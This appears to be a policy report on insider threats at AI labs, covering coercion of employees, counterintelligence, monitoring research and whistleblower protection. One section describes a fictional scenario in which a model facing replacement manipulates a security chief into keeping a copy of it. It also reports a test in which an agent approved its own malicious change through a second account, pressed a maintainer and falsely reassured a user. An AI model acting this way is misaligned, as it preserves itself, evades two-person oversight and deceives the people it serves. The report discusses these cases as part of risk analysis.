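Two-person approval can protect staff as well as secrets, because a criminal gains little by threatening one employee if no employee can take the weights alone. A robbery in Belfast shows where this protection fails.

On Sunday 19 December 2004, a gang went to the homes of Kevin McMullan and Chris Ward, two Northern Bank employees who each held one of the keys to the vault at the bank's headquarters. Men dressed as police officers got into McMullan's house by telling him that a relative had been in a road accident. He told the court that they put a gun to his head and said they would kill his wife if anything went wrong (The Irish Times, *Northern Bank official tells of threats to kill wife*). Ward recalled other gang members telling him that they knew everything about him and his family, and that he and his family were dead if he did not cooperate (The Irish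 Times, *Northern Bank man tells of ordeal*).

The next morning both men went to work as usual, on the gang's orders. According to RTÉ's *Ward acquitted of Northern Bank robbery*, Ward walked out at 6 p.m. with about £1 million in a holdall and handed it to a man in the street, which police believed was a rehearsal. The two men then loaded crates of banknotes into a van, which came back an hour later for more. The gang took £26.5 million, and the police and the bank did not fully understand what had happened until nearly midnight.

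The bank had split control of the vault between two people, so the gang seized both. This meant occupying two homes and guarding more hostages. In Dublin in 2009, by contrast, a gang got €7.6 million out of the Bank of Ireland through a single junior employee by holding his girlfriend and two other people hostage. But the extra work of seizing two people was small compared with the amount stolen, and a theft worth billions would justify seizing more.

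How well a two-person rule protects an AI company depends largely on whether outsiders can tell in advance who the second person will be. Northern Bank had a rota, and both key holders were on the same shift in the same building. If software picks the approver at random from a larger group when the request arrives, a gang can't know whose family to threaten. An approver in another city would be even harder to reach. The rule deters threats only if attackers know about it, so companies have some reason to publicise it, as Anthropic has done.

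Choosing the approver at random doesn't help if the approver suspects nothing. A frightened engineer can file an ordinary request with a plausible reason, and an honest colleague may approve it. This is one reason to combine approval with an egress limit. The Belfast gang told Ward that it would take him away for 24 hours. Under a tight limit, copying the weights would take months, and hardly any gang could hold a family hostage for that long.

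Two-person approval does not protect a training method that one engineer knows by heart, so it does not reduce the incentive to threaten that engineer. The people most exposed to coercion may therefore be senior researchers rather than the administrators who handle model weights.

Ward's later treatment matters as much as the robbery. Police arrested him in November 2005, and prosecutors charged him with being the gang's inside man. Their case was circumstantial and rested heavily on how he came to be on the late shift that day. It collapsed during the trial in 2008 over differences in the evidence about the rota, and prosecutors accepted that the rota change had been a chance decision by management. The judge found Ward not guilty and called the decision to stop the case "fully justified and proper", according to the Irish Times' *Northern Bank robbery case collapses in Belfast*.

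Investigators could not easily tell coercion from complicity, because a coerced employee and a willing accomplice do the same things in the same order. But an employee who knows Ward's story could reasonably conclude that reporting a threat to the police may lead to nearly three years as a suspect.

### Pressure through relatives abroad

A government can threaten an employee's relatives who live in its territory without sending anyone to the employee's home. Warnings about this usually concern China, and they mix established facts with suspicion.

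Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law, passed in 2017, requires organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. Article 8 requires the intelligence services to respect human rights and people's lawful interests, but a citizen under pressure would have little chance of enforcing this. The law does not prove that the state has called on any particular person, and most Chinese researchers abroad may never hear from an intelligence officer.

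Chinese authorities have also pressured relatives to influence people in the United States. In 2018 Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, reported that the authorities in Xinjiang had detained family members of several of its Uyghur journalists in Washington. In a case that a Brooklyn jury decided in 2023, prosecutors showed that people working for Beijing had brought a former official's elderly father from China to New Jersey to press his son to return and face charges. Both cases show that the method exists, but the aims were to silence reporters and to force the former official home, and neither case involved a company's secrets.

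So far, the manipulation or coercion of AI company employees is only suspected. OODA Loop's *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024) warns of employees "pressured into spying by their authoritarian home countries" but gives no example. Bill Priestap, a former head of FBI counterintelligence, said he had seen elevated levels of cases in which foreign intelligence groups exploited employees of US firms. He adds in Folha de S.Paulo's *Empresas do Vale do Silício reforçam segurança após casos de espionagem chinesa* (2024) that ties to certain countries can make people vulnerable even if they mean their employer no harm. He did not name a case, and his consultancy sells advice on this risk.

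No public case seems to show a government threatening the relatives of an AI company's employee to obtain the company's secrets. This is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because victims may keep quiet to protect their families. But a defendant who had acted under threat would have a strong reason to tell the judge, and no defendant in the known AI cases is reported to have done so.

The distinction affects how a company should treat staff with family in China, Iran or Saudi Arabia. If it treats them all as already partly recruited, it will insult many loyal employees and give anyone who is threatened a good reason to hide it. The same Folha article reports concern about growing xenophobia at US technology companies, which employ many people of Asian descent.

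### What AI companies tell their staff

In one of OpenAI's training scenarios, a spy befriends an employee who is at a San Francisco playground with their child. The spy keeps turning up with a child too, makes small talk and asks about work. The Wall Street Journal described the training in October 2026, in an article carried by Mint, and does not report that the scenario happened to anyone. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

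OpenAI's leaders have told staff that competitors and state-backed groups might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. To illustrate seduction, the company tells a story in which foreign spies sent a woman with champagne to the hotel room of a US diplomat in Russia, then another woman when he declined, and then a young man. The company also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office, to use privacy screens on public transport, and to wipe whiteboards after use in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff.

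These instructions are easy to give and address real weaknesses. A logo on a jacket shows a spy in a café whom to target, and D'iu allegedly photographed employees' laptop screens in a coffee shop near their office. The advice about strangers is harder to apply, because a parent can't treat everyone at a playground as a spy. Employees would need less judgement to follow an instruction to report anyone who repeatedly asks about their work.

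Neither OpenAI nor the other companies have published evidence that the training changes what people do. A company could test it fairly easily by hiring someone to approach staff at conferences and counting how many report the approach. Companies commonly run such tests with phishing emails, but in-person tests would be more intrusive. Employees would be right to resent a company that sent people to playgrounds to pretend to befriend them.

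Nobody knows how many real approaches there are. Randy Watt, whose firm assesses security threats for companies, told the Journal that "catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no basis for that ratio, and one arrest isn't enough to estimate it.

### Hiring spy-catchers

Ma reports that AI companies have also begun to hire people who used to do this work for governments, citing figures that the workforce data company Revelio Labs collected and Reuters compiled.

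| Company | Counterintelligence hires in 2024 | In 2025 | In 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Counterintelligence hiring more than doubled at both AI developers in 2026, with most salaries between $200,000 and $500,000. Revelio's figures count new staff, not team size, and depend on which jobs it classes as counterintelligence. Both companies were growing quickly, so the number of security staff per employee may have risen much less.

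Constantin, citing the Financial Times, reports that some of Anthropic's recruits from US intelligence have "internal risk" roles, which involve monitoring the company's own staff. They may be asked both to catch employees who steal and to help those who are being manipulated or coerced. A former counterintelligence officer will probably recognise an attempt to recruit or coerce an employee faster than a human resources manager would. But an employee who has just been threatened may not want to tell someone whose job is to find spies.

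Executives pose a particular problem because they can ignore advice. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 after admitting an affair with a woman whom US officials reportedly believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China denied espionage. Nvidia's board reinstated him on 23 November and said his return posed no national security risk, according to NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026). PBS News reported in December that Huang disputes that the woman was a Chinese asset.

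Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security chiefs, said in The Straits Times' *Help wanted* that "security teams don't have a veto" over an executive's private life. O'Neill proposes giving colleagues a way to intervene when an executive won't listen. That probably means letting them go to the board, since few employees will challenge the person who sets their pay.

### Giving people a way out

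The best-documented success came in 2020, when a Tesla employee told the company that a Russian man, Egor Kriuchkov, had tried to recruit them to plant malicious software in its network. His associates planned to steal Tesla's data and demand a ransom. Prosecutors said he offered the employee $1 million. The FBI stopped the attack before it began, according to Finansavisen's *Russer tiltalt for å ha planlagt hackangrep i Tesla* (2021), which adds that nobody had shown a link to the Russian government.

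The Tesla employee had done nothing wrong and so had little to fear from reporting. Someone who has already accepted a dinner, a fee or a few thousand dollars has more to fear. A company can promise not to punish staff who report such things before it finds out. Without that condition, an employee caught stealing could claim to have been about to confess. The company can't promise immunity from prosecution, so it should pay for independent legal advice before the employee makes a full statement.

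An employee under threat should probably lose access to the most sensitive systems for a while, partly so that they can truthfully tell the blackmailer they can no longer help. But if they also lose a bonus, credit for a project or the respect of colleagues, the next person who is threatened will keep quiet. Vetting staff by their foreign contacts would also discourage disclosure, because employees who declare every contact will look riskier than those who declare none.

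Employees whose families are threatened need help outside the office. Staff need a phone number that someone answers at night, and that person should already know whom to call at the police and the FBI. In September 2026 an employee whom D'iu was allegedly following tried to lose him for part of a journey of nearly 30 miles, then called 911. The dispatcher told her to drive to a San Francisco police station, according to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*. A company can also pay for a hotel, guards or a lawyer. It can do much less for parents in another country, though it can raise the case with its own government and help with visas if they want to leave.

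A duress signal lets a person ask for help while appearing to obey. It is usually a second passcode that opens the door or account as normal but silently alerts security. The system must behave exactly as the attacker expects, because a refused login could get a hostage killed. The response must also be quiet. McMullan had heard that his wife would die if the robbery went wrong, and someone in his position may not dare to use a signal if they expect it to bring sirens. A company could agree with the police in advance that they will respond to a signal by watching and tracing first.

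A bank that gets a silent alarm still has to let real money go, but an AI company's computer system could respond to a duress code by slowing the transfer or supplying a useless file in place of the weights. The attacker might test the file, so a slow transfer is probably safer for the hostages. No AI company seems to have said publicly whether it uses duress codes. There is a good case for not describing them in detail, but staff need to know they exist.

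Companies can make targets harder to find by limiting what employees publish about their jobs. Binance forbids staff who don't deal with the public to keep LinkedIn profiles, according to UNN's *Through a fake job interview*. Its representative would not tell reporters whether the engineer had broken that rule. A similar ban would be hard to impose on AI researchers, who put their names on papers and expect to be known for their work. A narrower rule would be a small burden. Researchers could list their employer and publications but leave out which systems they administer, and the company could keep secret who approves access to the weights.

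Financial and legal help removes some of the leverage that could be used to coerce employees. An employee with gambling debts could take a confidential loan from a scheme that the company funds but an outside firm runs, so that managers never see the names. An employee whose visa depends on the job might need an immigration lawyer. The best protection against blackmail over a private matter may be for employees to know that the company wouldn't care. These measures should reach contractors, since the Coinbase bribes went to support agents, but a company usually has less contact with contractors and less control over their pay. There is little published evidence on how many thefts such schemes prevent. They are cheap compared with Coinbase's losses, and they help employees even if no spy ever approaches them.

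### Could an AI system do the persuading?

One of five invented scenarios in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) involves manipulation by a developer's own internal model. The company's security chief grows attached to the model, which is about to be replaced. The model plays on this attachment, and he decides to keep a copy. The company requires a second person's approval, which he gets by giving a plausible reason to a colleague who trusts him.

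This scenario is fictional, written to help experts estimate risks, and nobody has reported an AI system persuading an employee to take weights. Most of the eight researchers who judged the five scenarios found at least four realistic, but the group disagreed strongly about which was riskiest and whether emotional attachment would work at all. Levy and colleagues expect today's leading models to have an extremely low tendency to manipulate people unprompted.

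The closest real event happened in the UK AI Security Institute's test in July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos 5, acting as an agent, approved its own malicious change through a second account. It also emailed the project's maintainer, pressing them to accept the change, and falsely reassured a user who asked about it. A bystander noticed, and the maintainer closed the request. The agent was trying to persuade strangers on a public website, so the attempt provides little evidence about how an engineer would respond to a model they use every day.

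## Whether monitoring damages trust

A company relies on its staff to report suspicious recruiters, threats and colleagues' odd behaviour, but it also records much of what they do and may read their messages. Employees who think the company sees them as suspects may stop volunteering information, and some may feel less bound by the rules. Supporters of monitoring reply that it deters some thieves and catches others, and that goodwill is a weak defence when one dishonest engineer could do enormous damage.

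Most research on the question is about ordinary workplaces and what psychologists call electronic performance monitoring, the use of technology to record and analyse what people do at work. *Electronic performance monitoring* (2024) reports that nearly 80% of US employers use it. Most of them want to know how hard people are working, and few use it to detect spies.

### The evidence that monitoring works

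The best evidence that monitoring deters theft comes from restaurants. In 2015 Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee studied 392 restaurants whose owners had installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing employees changed their behaviour rather than because thieves left. Monitoring can also improve ordinary work. Bhave's *The Invisible Eye?* (2014) found that employees whose managers assessed them more often scored better on call quality.

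In both settings the employer could tell good conduct from bad, and staff could expect it to notice either. An AI company can also do this with its model weights, since few people have any reason to copy them. It is much harder with research notes, because reading them is part of the job.

The case for monitoring is stronger because the companies have added thousands of employees in a few years, and colleagues can no longer be expected to know each other well. In the Wall Street Journal article that Mint carried, Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risk, said that employers traditionally check who someone is and then trust what they do. That approach can miss a threat that develops after hiring, as it did with Linwei Ding.

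Records can also protect honest staff, for instance by showing that a suspected engineer never opened a leaked document. Without records, a company would have to rely more on rumour, which would probably be worse for unpopular and foreign employees.

### Whether monitored people break more rules

The best-known evidence against monitoring comes from *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022). It begins with a survey of more than 100 US employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to report taking unapproved breaks, ignoring instructions, damaging property, stealing office equipment and working slowly on purpose.

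The survey could not show whether monitoring or theft came first, because an employer with a theft problem has more reason to install cameras. The researchers therefore ran an experiment with another 200 employees. They gave everyone a series of tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and then gave everyone a chance to cheat. The half who were told they were under surveillance cheated more.

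Thiel and colleagues attribute this to a reduced sense of responsibility. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. People may feel less need to keep themselves honest when the company has taken on that job. The effect was weaker when the researchers treated participants fairly, by being respectful and paying the cash reward they had promised.

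In an experiment reported in *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (Burbano and Chiles, 2021), giving workers an ethics code reduced misconduct, but also telling them that they were being monitored largely cancelled the benefit. Burbano and Chiles found suggestive evidence that the workers felt less trusted. An AI company that trains its staff to feel responsible for security could therefore undo some of the training's effect by the way it announces its monitoring.

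Two meta-analyses have pooled the results of many such studies to estimate an average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) covered 73 samples and 17,512 people. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees' job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) covered 70 samples. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

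| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues, 2020 | Siegel and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (may be zero) | −0.10 |
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Performance | 0.05 (may be zero) | −0.01 (may be zero) |
| Rule-breaking and other harmful conduct | No separate estimate | 0.09 |

These effects are small. If a company monitored half of its staff, a correlation of 0.09 would mean that about 55% of the monitored half broke rules more than the typical employee, compared with about 45% of the others. The estimate comes from 11 samples, including data from Thiel's team, so it does not independently confirm their result. Only one sample came from a laboratory. The rest mostly compare workplaces or people as they are, so they share the survey's difficulty in separating cause from effect. The outcomes, which included wasting time online, were reported by employees or their co-workers.

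The finding that monitoring increases stress is more secure, since both teams reported it. Ravid, White and colleagues expanded their analysis to 94 samples in the published version of their paper, *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (2022). They found no evidence that monitoring improves performance, and stress rose whatever the type of monitoring. Overall, monitoring seems to make work somewhat more stressful and may slightly increase petty misconduct. The research offers little evidence that it turns loyal employees against their employer.

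### How far an AI company resembles a call centre

Many of the field studies took place in call centres, where work is standardised and managers already measure it closely. AI researchers have far more freedom than call centre workers, do work that is hard to measure and can usually find another job quickly. Half of the studies in Siegel's meta-analysis date from 2009 or earlier.

Security monitoring is also a different type of monitoring, so it may do less harm than these averages suggest. In Siegel's data, the correlation with stress was 0.27 where the system gave workers feedback on their performance and about zero where it did not. Job satisfaction suffered more when workers had performance targets to meet. A system that checks for copying of the weights gives no feedback and sets no targets, and most engineers would rarely notice it. That could change if managers began using the same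 logs to judge how hard people work.

Many of the researchers AI companies want to hire come from universities and expect openness. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance* describes research by Holt, Lang and Sutton (2017), in which people were less likely to accept a job at a company with heavy monitoring and thought the company less ethical. Giving them the usual justifications for monitoring did not improve their view of the company's ethics. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, so a small loss of applicants would matter more to them than to a call centre.

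The biggest gap is between petty misconduct and theft of secrets, since none of these studies measured anything like Ding's conduct. Some arithmetic shows why this matters. Suppose monitoring stops a share *s* of harmful insiders before they do damage, but resentment increases the number of harmful insiders by a fraction *g*. The number who succeed is then multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *s*), so monitoring reduces harm only if

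*s* > *g* / (1 + *g*)

The 55% and 45% above correspond to an increase of about 20%. If resentment increased serious theft by the same proportion, monitoring would have to stop more than 17% of harmful insiders to be worthwhile. But thieves may be at the extreme end of a bell curve of willingness to break rules, where a small shift in the whole curve changes the number of people by a much larger proportion. If one person in a thousand would be a thief without monitoring, the same correlation implies about 80% more thieves, and monitoring would have to stop about 45% of them.

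These figures depend on the doubtful assumptions that monitoring causes the misconduct and that petty and serious rule-breaking have the same roots. They also leave out people whom monitoring deters. Even so, they suggest that monitoring is easier to justify where it is likely to work. A system that can reliably stop someone from slowly copying the weights would pass either test, but reading everyone's messages to find the few people who might leak an idea might not.

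A company could learn much more by introducing a new monitoring tool to its teams in random order. It could then compare teams that have the tool with teams still waiting for it, looking at how many people resigned, how they answered anonymous surveys, and how often they reported mistakes and suspicious approaches. Thefts are too rare to compare this way, but reports to the security team are common enough, and losing them would directly weaken the company's defences. No AI company seems to have published such a comparison.

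### Positive deterrence

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has proposed a defence it calls positive deterrence, which aims to have staff protect the organisation because they feel that it values them and treats them fairly. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* contrasts this approach with "command and control", meaning rules, technical limits, monitoring and punishment.

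The institute's researchers note that most people who harm their employer began as loyal employees, and that some changed after a personal or professional crisis that the organisation handled badly. Fair pay, clear criteria for promotion, help during a crisis and supervisors who listen might prevent some of this. The researchers would add these measures to command and control, which they still consider essential. They also think that an organisation that keeps tightening controls eventually loses so much goodwill that further tightening no longer makes it safer.

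The idea that supporting staff reduces insider threats deserves better evidence than it has. Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016), in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, based their model on three insider incidents and a survey of organisations that share information about insider threats. Carnegie Mellon University's *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives in Reducing Insider Threat* (2017) gives the survey's results. Only 23 of about 90 organisations answered. Each additional point on the scale of how supported staff felt was associated with about one point less on the scale of computer misuse by insiders, a statistically significant relationship.

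The members of that group run insider-risk programmes, so the same people were probably judging both how supportive their employer was and how often its staff misbehaved. Someone proud of their organisation might rate it well on both. An organisation with few incidents may also find it easier to be supportive. The 2016 abstract calls the work "a first step", which seems right.

Good treatment would probably have made little difference in some of the known AI cases. Abdulrahman Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, and Xuechen Li, whom xAI is suing, had both received shares worth millions of dollars, and Ding had his own start-up. Neither the charges nor xAI's complaint cites a grievance as the motive. A supportive manager also cannot match every outside opportunity.

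Fair treatment could do more for careless and frightened employees, who are more likely to come forward if they expect it. A follow-up survey by CyLab, Carnegie Mellon's security and privacy institute, found that insider-risk staff worried that relying too much on controls would reduce trust, productivity and retention and infringe employees' rights. The recommended practices are mostly things a good employer would do anyway, so a company loses little if they have only a small effect on theft.

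### Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo

Monitoring can also damage a company by silencing people who object to what it is doing. An employee who plans to report a safety problem may open documents outside their own project, copy some of them and contact a stranger late at night, as a spy might. Software that looks for unusual behaviour would flag both the employee and the spy, as would the kind of leak search that OpenAI reportedly runs. A person has to tell them apart by judging what the information is, who receives it and why.

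In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the OpenAI team that worked on controlling future AI systems, wrote an internal memo about the company's security. A Reuters article in The Indian Express gives its title as "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab". He called OpenAI's protection of its model weights and main research secrets against foreign states "egregiously insufficient". He shared the memo with colleagues and some of the company's leaders and, after an outsider broke into OpenAI, with board members.

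OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in The Information that it had fired him and another researcher for allegedly leaking information. Two months later he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the human resources department had formally warned him for taking the memo to the board, and that one of its staff had called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

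Aschenbrenner says that months after the warning, a lawyer questioned him about his views on AI progress and government involvement, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he had done when the board briefly removed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. He was one of the few employees who had not signed a letter supporting Altman's return. The company also searched all his digital files and found that he had sent a document about preparing for advanced AI to three outside researchers.

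Aschenbrenner said that sharing safety ideas in this way was normal at OpenAI and that he had first removed a sensitive reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, by 2027 or 2028. He said OpenAI's public statements already implied that schedule. He said the company accused him of being unforthcoming because he hadn't remembered whom he had sent the document to. According to Aschenbrenner, the company told him the security memo was the reason it was firing him instead of giving him another warning.

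OpenAI disputes the former researcher's account of his departure. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the company's reply that the concerns he raised "did not lead to his separation". A spokesperson added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his claims about its security and his departure. OpenAI has not published the records of the investigation, so outsiders cannot check either account.

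The two accounts may be compatible. A company could dismiss someone for sharing a document and count an earlier warning against him when choosing the punishment. Its lawyers could then say the document was the reason, and he could say he would have kept his job without the memo. Other employees would still learn that taking a security concern to the board is risky. *OpenAI #8*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, goes further and argues that OpenAI treated any raising of concerns as a threat.

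The order of events also matters. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, OpenAI first searched everything he had written there and found the document that way. After a year at a company that discusses work constantly over chat, most employees have probably sent something that breaks a strict reading of the rules, so a manager who can search anyone's history can find grounds to dismiss almost anyone. The company also has a good argument that an employer must be able to act against someone who sends internal documents outside, even if that person has raised valid concerns, because otherwise a thief could gain immunity by filing a complaint first.

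Later events suggest that some of the warnings were useful. Several former employees told Reuters they were not surprised when OpenAI found a recorder in its conference room. Three people said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models. OpenAI says it now does. Staff often know about weak controls before the security team does, so a company that frightens them into silence loses an easy source of warnings.

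### Exit agreements and whistleblower protection

OpenAI also used exit agreements to discourage criticism from former employees. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the company offered him equity worth close to a million dollars if he signed one, and that he refused. In May 2024 Vox reported that departing employees risked losing equity they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise OpenAI. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause allowing it to do so should not have been in its documents. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the promise bound both sides.

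In June 2024, a group of current and former employees published an open letter asking for stronger protection. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reports that many of them feared retaliation. The group wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers of AI were not yet regulated. Aschenbrenner's memo illustrates the gap, since weak protection of model weights was not in itself illegal.

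The signatories wanted companies to drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks and to provide an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who go public after other routes have failed. This request is the hardest to reconcile with security, because the employee would decide alone when the other routes had failed and which secrets the public needed. The letter said such people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily.

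Companies have since adopted some of these ideas. In 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline that accepts anonymous reports. In its scaling policy of October 2024, Anthropic provided an anonymous way to report breaches of that policy and promised not to use non-disparagement terms in ways that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Without a published policy, employees at the other companies may not know in advance which reports their employer would protect.

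California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from retaliating against certain employees who report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or fix it. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other requirements.

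Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. If an employee shows that a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Under this rule, a court hearing a dispute like the one over Aschenbrenner's dismissal would not have to decide whether the document or the memo was the only cause.

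However, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and most other staff. It does not protect disclosures to journalists. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident.

Aschenbrenner might have had some protection if he had written his memo today. Large developers must now publish how they secure unreleased weights and follow what they publish, so a safety researcher who told the board that the company was breaking its own rules would have a good argument for protection. The argument would be weaker for a complaint about poorly protected research methods, and the law would probably not protect sending a document to outside researchers. It is uncertain whether a court would find that Aschenbrenner's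 job counted as managing these risks.

### What researchers lose when they cannot read each other's work

Compartments can suppress criticism even when nobody is monitored, because staff can't object to a project they don't know about. Compartments also slow the work and remove chances for colleagues on different teams to connect their ideas. These losses are hard to measure because nobody knows which conversations would have mattered.

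Evidence from the Second World War gives some idea of how secrecy affects invention. The US Patent Office placed secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications during the war. The economist Daniel Gross found that the orders helped to keep the technology out of public view but also hindered later invention that would have built on it. His study concerns secrecy between organisations. The loss is probably smaller inside one company, where people can still learn about a project by joining it.

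Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, tried a compromise between secrecy and openness. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider project, wanted scientists to know only what their own tasks required. The laboratory's director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, won permission for regular meetings where its scientists could discuss the work as a whole, behind guarded fences. The arrangement helped them solve problems that crossed disciplines, but it did not stop the physicist Klaus Fuchs from passing the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

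Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to keep some openness, but that some OpenAI employees now worry this is too risky as AI becomes more capable. Demands for restriction therefore come from staff as well as managers. OpenAI calls protecting its technology "a matter of national importance" and says it has restricted its most sensitive work, but it has not said how much collaboration it has lost as a result.

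A company can reduce the loss by showing researchers a short description of each project and letting them ask its owner for details. Some projects are so sensitive that even the description would help a rival, but a company that hides every project would have to do without much of its staff's judgement.

### Rules that might preserve trust

Researchers have tested whether openness, restraint and fair treatment make monitoring less damaging. Nobody seems to have tested most of the other proposals inside a company, though several address weaknesses seen in the known cases.

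Restrained monitoring focuses more on valuable systems than on people. An alarm on the weights file affects only those who open it, while a program that scores everyone's messages affects the whole staff. In a 2020 analysis by Ravid and colleagues, less invasive monitoring was associated with better attitudes. Attitudes were slightly positive when monitoring was for safety or record-keeping and clearly worse when it was meant to judge performance, though the safety and record-keeping result came from only three samples. Watching systems cannot catch someone who repeats an idea to a friend, so a company that chooses this approach accepts some theft that broader surveillance might have caught.

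The evidence for publishing monitoring rules is mixed. Ravid's team found that workers had better attitudes where monitoring was more transparent, and Thiel and colleagues cite a survey in which explaining its scope and purpose raised acceptance by about 70%. But Siegel, König and Jörg, in *An expanded view on electronic monitoring* (2025), surveyed fewer than 400 blue-collar workers at 29 German organisations and found that monitoring was associated with more stress, whatever purpose workers thought it had. A supervisor who consulted them or an influential works council (a body of elected staff representatives) did not weaken this association. Publishing the rules is still worthwhile because employees can then challenge a company that monitors them more than its rules allow. The UK's data protection regulator has advised employers since 2023 to tell workers about monitoring, define its purpose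 and use the least intrusive means.

A company can publish what it collects, who may read it and how long it keeps it, without revealing what triggers an alert. It also has to keep to those limits. Thiel's team gives the example of Symphony, a messaging service for financial firms, which lets managers monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and the law require. Their experiment is the best evidence that fair treatment reduces cheating, but it was short, and the fair treatment consisted of politeness and prompt payment, which are very different from a fair investigation at work.

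Security investigators should not report to the managers whom a leak embarrasses. Managers could still ask them to find out who sent a document outside. The outsider who approves the reading of messages would also have to approve any search of a person's whole history, and would rule out questions about loyalty or board politics. *Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence* recommends that investigators look for evidence of innocence as well as guilt, to counter the tendency to confirm an early suspicion. That recommendation is based on psychological research, not on a trial of the procedure.

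Reporting channels need protection from the company's own monitoring. An anonymous hotline doesn't protect staff much if network logs show who opened its web page, or if a search tool for leaks can read the reports. An outside firm could run the channel and accept calls from personal phones, and the company could exclude the channel and messages to lawyers and regulators from its logs and searches. A thief might try to move files out through the channel, so it should accept written descriptions rather than files, and the evidence should stay where it is until an authorised investigator collects it.

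Some evidence suggests that companies benefit when people use their internal reporting channels. In a 2020 study of hundreds of US companies, the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found that those with more internal reports later faced fewer and smaller fines and lawsuits. The comparison doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines and lawsuits, but it suggests that a company should worry more if its hotline gets few reports than if it gets many.

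An appeal gives employees a chance to correct a mistake, which matters because most alerts concern innocent people. Someone outside the investigation should hear the appeal, and the employee should learn enough about the evidence to respond. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute recommend pairing punishments with confidential grievance procedures. In a case of suspected espionage, a company may have to delay telling the employee until the police have acted, but could still have a director or an outside lawyer review the decision in the meantime.

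Executives should follow the same rules, partly because they know the most. Employees who must lock up their phones will notice if the chief executive keeps one, and the Thiel experiment suggests that people who feel unfairly treated are more likely to cheat under monitoring. Alerts about executives should go to the board, which also needs the power to order a search without the executives' consent. Aschenbrenner says that OpenAI warned him for going to its board, and sending alerts to the board will not work in a company where staff expect that response.

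## What companies have promised and what the law requires

Most of the safeguards described so far are voluntary, and a company that drops one usually doesn't have to tell anyone. The main public promises are in frontier safety frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the safeguards the developer would then apply. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The frameworks mention insiders mostly in explaining how a company will protect model weights, so the promises rarely cover the training methods that employees can remember and take with them.

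### Five companies' frameworks

Anthropic gives the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the current version of which took effect on 8 July, commits the company to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. These apply to models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make chemical or biological weapons. When Anthropic set out the security part of ASL-3 in May 2025, it promised robust controls against employees who had no access to the systems that process weights, but not against employees who had that access or could request it, or against anyone compromised by a state.

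OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires security controls once a model reaches what the company calls High capability. Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI as wanting safeguards that withstand "malicious actors (either internal or external)". This wording covers all insiders but doesn't specify how well-placed an insider the controls should be able to stop.

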